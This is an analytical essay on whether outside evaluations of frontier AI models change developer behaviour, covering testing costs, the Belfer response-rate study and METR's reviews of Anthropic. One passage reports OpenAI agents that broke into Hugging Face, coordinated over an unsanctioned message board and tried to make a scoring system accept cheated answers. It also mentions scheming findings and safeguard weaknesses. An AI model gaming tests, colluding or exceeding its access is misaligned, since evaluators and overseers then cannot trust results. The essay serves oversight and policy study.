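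Critics of a mandate can reasonably ask who would do the testing. If ten developers each released three models a year, and every model needed a test for each of the Code's four named risks, with each test taking five people 20 working days, the total would be 12,000 person-days a year, or about 55 people working full-time. The few hundred people in the field could do this, though biologists who can also test models would be in short supply.

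Mandatory testing is practical only if the law covers a small number of models. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. On the same assumptions, two hundred models a year would need about 360 full-time testers, which could be everyone in the field. To keep the number of models small, governments would have to keep raising the threshold or base it on capability.

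It is harder to stop developers and evaluators from doing only what a compulsory test requires. The Code requires open-ended testing and state-of-the-art methods to avoid this, but its flexibility depends on words like "appropriate", which a regulator will find difficult to enforce. It would be better to set firm rules for things that are easy to check, such as the number of days allowed for testing, the versions supplied and the evaluator's right to publish, and leave the choice of attacks to the evaluator.

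Newsom's veto and Cotra's criticism of AI auditing both reflect the worry that requiring models to pass an evaluation could give people false confidence about risks nobody yet knows how to test for. This is a good reason not to treat an evaluator's approval as proof of safety, but a law could still require evaluators to report their findings without certifying that a model is safe.

Cost matters mainly for smaller developers and deeper investigations. At METR's prices, a six-day investigation costs about $400,000, or 0.08% of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold. A two-month investigation costs more than $10 million, at least 2% of that company's revenue. A law could require short tests of every company it covers and reserve long investigations for the few with the most capable models or a recent serious incident.

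## Do outside findings change what companies do?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), the largest study of this question, found no specific and proportionate response on the public record to 154 (86%) of 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. A team at the Harvard research centre collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The team classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that a test of an identifiable model or developer had revealed a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise.

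Policymakers did little more. The team could document that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### What the Belfer figure leaves out

To count as a response, a mitigation had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the outside finding. Without these requirements, any statement that a company takes safety seriously might count. But they also exclude mitigations that a company made without disclosing them or crediting the finding.

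By this definition, a company that quietly fixes a flaw, or lists the fix among other improvements without crediting anyone, has not responded. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they fixed. The Belfer Center team therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently and in ways others can attribute and verify.

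SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra came too late for the study, but it shows how the Belfer rule could miss a real fix. OpenAI supplied a safer version after SecureBio's interim report, and SecureBio described the change in its own summary. The rule would count this change only if OpenAI had also credited SecureBio.

The 25 documented responses may also overstate evaluators' influence, because a company may thank an outsider for finding a flaw that its own staff were already fixing. Judging whether an evaluator changed what a company did means looking at the individual case and asking what the company would probably have done anyway.

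Those cases show that outside findings can lead a company to fix a flaw before release, delay or withhold a model, or correct a public claim. They can also put the company under pressure from the public and politicians.

### Fixes before release

The clearest examples of companies acting on outside findings are fixes. Besides the Astra case, OpenAI publicly credited the American institute, CAISI, with finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and said it had fixed them.

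Checking whether a fix worked is harder. The UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026 and found a weakness in its safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed this. In those campaigns, the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test that version, so it never confirmed that the weakness was gone.

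Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little harsh, since outside red-teamers took part in the campaigns. But OpenAI organised the campaigns and reported the result, and customers had no independent report on the final version.

With Astra, by contrast, SecureBio received the new version with a week left and ran the same test again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes making such retests routine. The company would document what it had changed and why, and the evaluator would retest in proportion to the problem. The evaluator would also check whether the fix had caused related failures elsewhere and whether it worked in the settings where people use the product.

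The main obstacle to outside findings changing what companies do is the release schedule. An evaluator who reports a flaw three days before launch can't retest unless the company delays the release. Developers could reserve the last week before a release for retesting, with no new tests allowed, but this would leave less time to find problems.

### Delayed and withheld releases

There is much less evidence that outside findings delay releases. In the best-known possible example, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card and released a later version that it said addressed the problem.

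Apollo's warning was serious, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But the advice concerned a version still in development. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have held back a finished model on Apollo's advice, or that the launch date changed.

Companies have also slowed training for reasons other than outside findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement-learning training to improve safety after the agent break-ins of 2026, as Cotra notes. Those incidents involved the companies' own agents, and Cotra does not attribute the slowdowns to an outside test.

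A company could also delay a launch without the public knowing, because it doesn't have to explain postponing a launch it never announced, and its evaluators may be bound to secrecy. So the lack of a clear public example is only weak evidence that evaluators never cause delays. Delays are still probably rarer than fixes, since a fix may take a few engineers a few days, while a delay can cost weeks of revenue and let a competitor launch first.

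### Corrected claims

Evaluators who review a company's written safety case can challenge what the company tells the public, as METR has done several times with Anthropic's risk reports.

The first reviews concerned sabotage, the risk that a model would secretly work against its users. In 2025 Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review changed during the process. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, said that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

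METR reviewed two versions of that second report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the content of the later version. Because METR published a review of each version, readers know that Anthropic revised the report while METR was examining it. They can't tell which changes METR prompted, since Anthropic's own staff may have wanted some of them.

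METR was much more critical of what Anthropic wrote about automated research. The worry is that AI could take over so much of the work of building AI that progress outruns people's ability to keep it safe. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR reached the same verdict in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), after allowing for the revisions it expected.

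METR kept its access after the criticism. On 12 August Anthropic let it begin a deeper investigation, which included the private version of Anthropic's next risk report. This is one of the few public tests of whether a developer will drop an evaluator that has criticised it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an important difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers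 more than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 sounds trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy, the company crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

- Its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
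- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

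Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its S-1, the filing it made before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This moved its public position closer to METR's. METR may have caused the change, since it had been questioning Anthropic's researchers for 11 weeks. But there are two other good explanations: Anthropic's models had improved since August, and a company selling shares has strong legal reasons not to understate a risk. The correction was also incomplete, because Anthropic said only that it might soon meet the threshold, when it may already have met it in July. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

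Anyone can check that Anthropic's wording changed, because both statements are public. But the gap between the public and private versions of the August report is publicly known only because an outsider read both. An evaluator that can compare the two versions and report the differences gives a company a reason to keep them consistent.

### Public and political pressure

METR's investigation at Anthropic also had the largest public effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and had benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computing and staffing. The team neither asked for nor got a chance to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current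 speed-up to AI.

These figures are very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica adds that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The METR team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by a rate of about 1.3 or 3.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that other laboratories could use the redacted details to go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

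According to NPR, the report nevertheless led to calls for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that the public can't see. He also observed that many people changed their minds after reading the report, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying similar things. A company that says its technology is advancing quickly may seem to be advertising, so confirmation from an outsider with nothing to sell can be informative even when the claim isn't new.

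The other prominent case is METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators could read records but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

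Even so, the investigators added to OpenAI's account. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board and had worked together for days on getting the scoring system to accept cheated answers. If the agents only wanted the answers, locking the answers away might be enough to prevent a repeat, but agents that try to deceive the scoring system could undermine any test.

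METR noted redactions in the text of its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore have more reason to trust this report than the one on Anthropic, even though the investigators had far less time.

Within weeks of the report, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. The report probably influenced the form of the promise more than the decision to make one. METR had shown that such an investigation was possible and had called for independent inquiries into serious incidents, but the break-in itself had alarmed the public and the industry, and NPR links OpenAI's promise to the details of the attack. Outsiders can at least compare the promise with the narrower programme that followed.

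### Credibility without power

Critics most often complain that this system lends companies credibility without giving evaluators any power. OpenAI writes that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and that it hopes they will "foster trust" in its testing. A company can gain that trust by inviting evaluators in and still be free to ignore them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

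OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though AISI could not verify the fix, which is good evidence for the complaint. Someone who knew only that a respected government institute had tested the model would probably have felt more reassured than the results justified. In such cases, outside testing can leave the public worse informed than no testing would.

Defenders of the system reply that publishing a finding can change a company's behaviour even if the evaluator has no formal power. A company that expects an embarrassing report may fix the problem first. Once the finding is published, customers, investors, journalists and legislators can react to it, and competitors can point to it. Anthropic's experience supports part of this reply. METR had no authority over the company but still made it publicly explain the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two".

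How well disclosure works probably depends on who the flaw would harm. If a model can be tricked into leaking customers' files, customers have a reason to choose another one. If it helps a stranger make a weapon, or might one day escape its developer's control, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. Customers have little reason to switch, so the pressure has to come from politicians, investors or the press. The Belfer study found only one case of binding action, which suggests that political pressure has been weak so far, though legislators have become much more interested in AI since the study's period ended in August.

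The complaint is therefore strongest for decisions about whether to release a model, and much weaker for particular flaws and claims. A company can fix a flaw or reword a claim with little effort, and a published finding may be enough to make it do so. Publication is less likely to make a company hold back a flagship product, given what that would cost.

Evaluators could gain some influence without a right to block releases. The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for embedded evaluators:

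- Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, listing any recommendations that the company had not yet addressed.
- The company would make a senior employee formally accountable for its response.
- It would publish a plan for the recommendations it intended to adopt, and report regularly on its progress.
- Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if nothing else had worked.

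The published reply would be the easiest of these to adopt. A company could mark each finding as fixed, disputed or accepted as a tolerable risk, with a sentence of explanation, and withhold any secret details. Readers could also answer the question that the Belfer team could not, because a finding without a reply would then mean that the company had not responded.

A few legal duties are also beginning to appear. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. But an auditor can check compliance without testing a model, and finding a dangerous ability would not necessarily mean that the company had broken the law.

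### The tests that nobody sees

All this evidence comes from published results of tests that companies allowed or couldn't prevent, so it is not a random sample of what outsiders could find.

METR's study of internal AI agents covered only the four companies that agreed to take part. A developer with worse monitoring would have had more reason to decline, so the study provides little evidence about companies that stayed out. Companies that take part can also steer evaluators towards the models and questions they are most comfortable with.

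Companies also influence what reaches the public. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared external testing before release and reported that some evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings. Google DeepMind wrote its reports on outside tests itself, and xAI did not name its evaluators. A company and an evaluator can even agree to publish no findings and not to disclose that a review took place.

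This makes it hard to say whether the Belfer figure is too high or too low. Suppose invited evaluators make 100 serious findings and companies fix 60 of them, so the true response rate is 60%. If companies welcome reports of problems they fixed but discourage reports of unfixed ones, the public might hear about 50 of the fixed findings and 10 of the others, and the rate would appear to be 83%. But evaluators might instead drop a finding from their reports once the company has fixed it, because it no longer describes the released model. If the public heard about only 10 fixed findings and 30 unfixed ones, the rate would appear to be 25%.

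The study's mix of sources also makes its overall response rate harder to interpret. Academics often test models already on the market without the company's involvement, and a company may be less likely to credit critics it didn't invite. Separate response rates for invited and uninvited work would be more informative than a single figure.

Medicine faced a similar problem when drug companies published their successful trials but not the others. One remedy was to register trials before they began, so that missing results would be noticeable. AI evaluators could do the same by publishing a short entry at the start of each engagement, naming the company, the evaluator, the risk under study and the expected date of a report. Anyone could then ask why a report had not appeared. Companies might want to hide the name of an unreleased model, but the entry could use a code number until launch.
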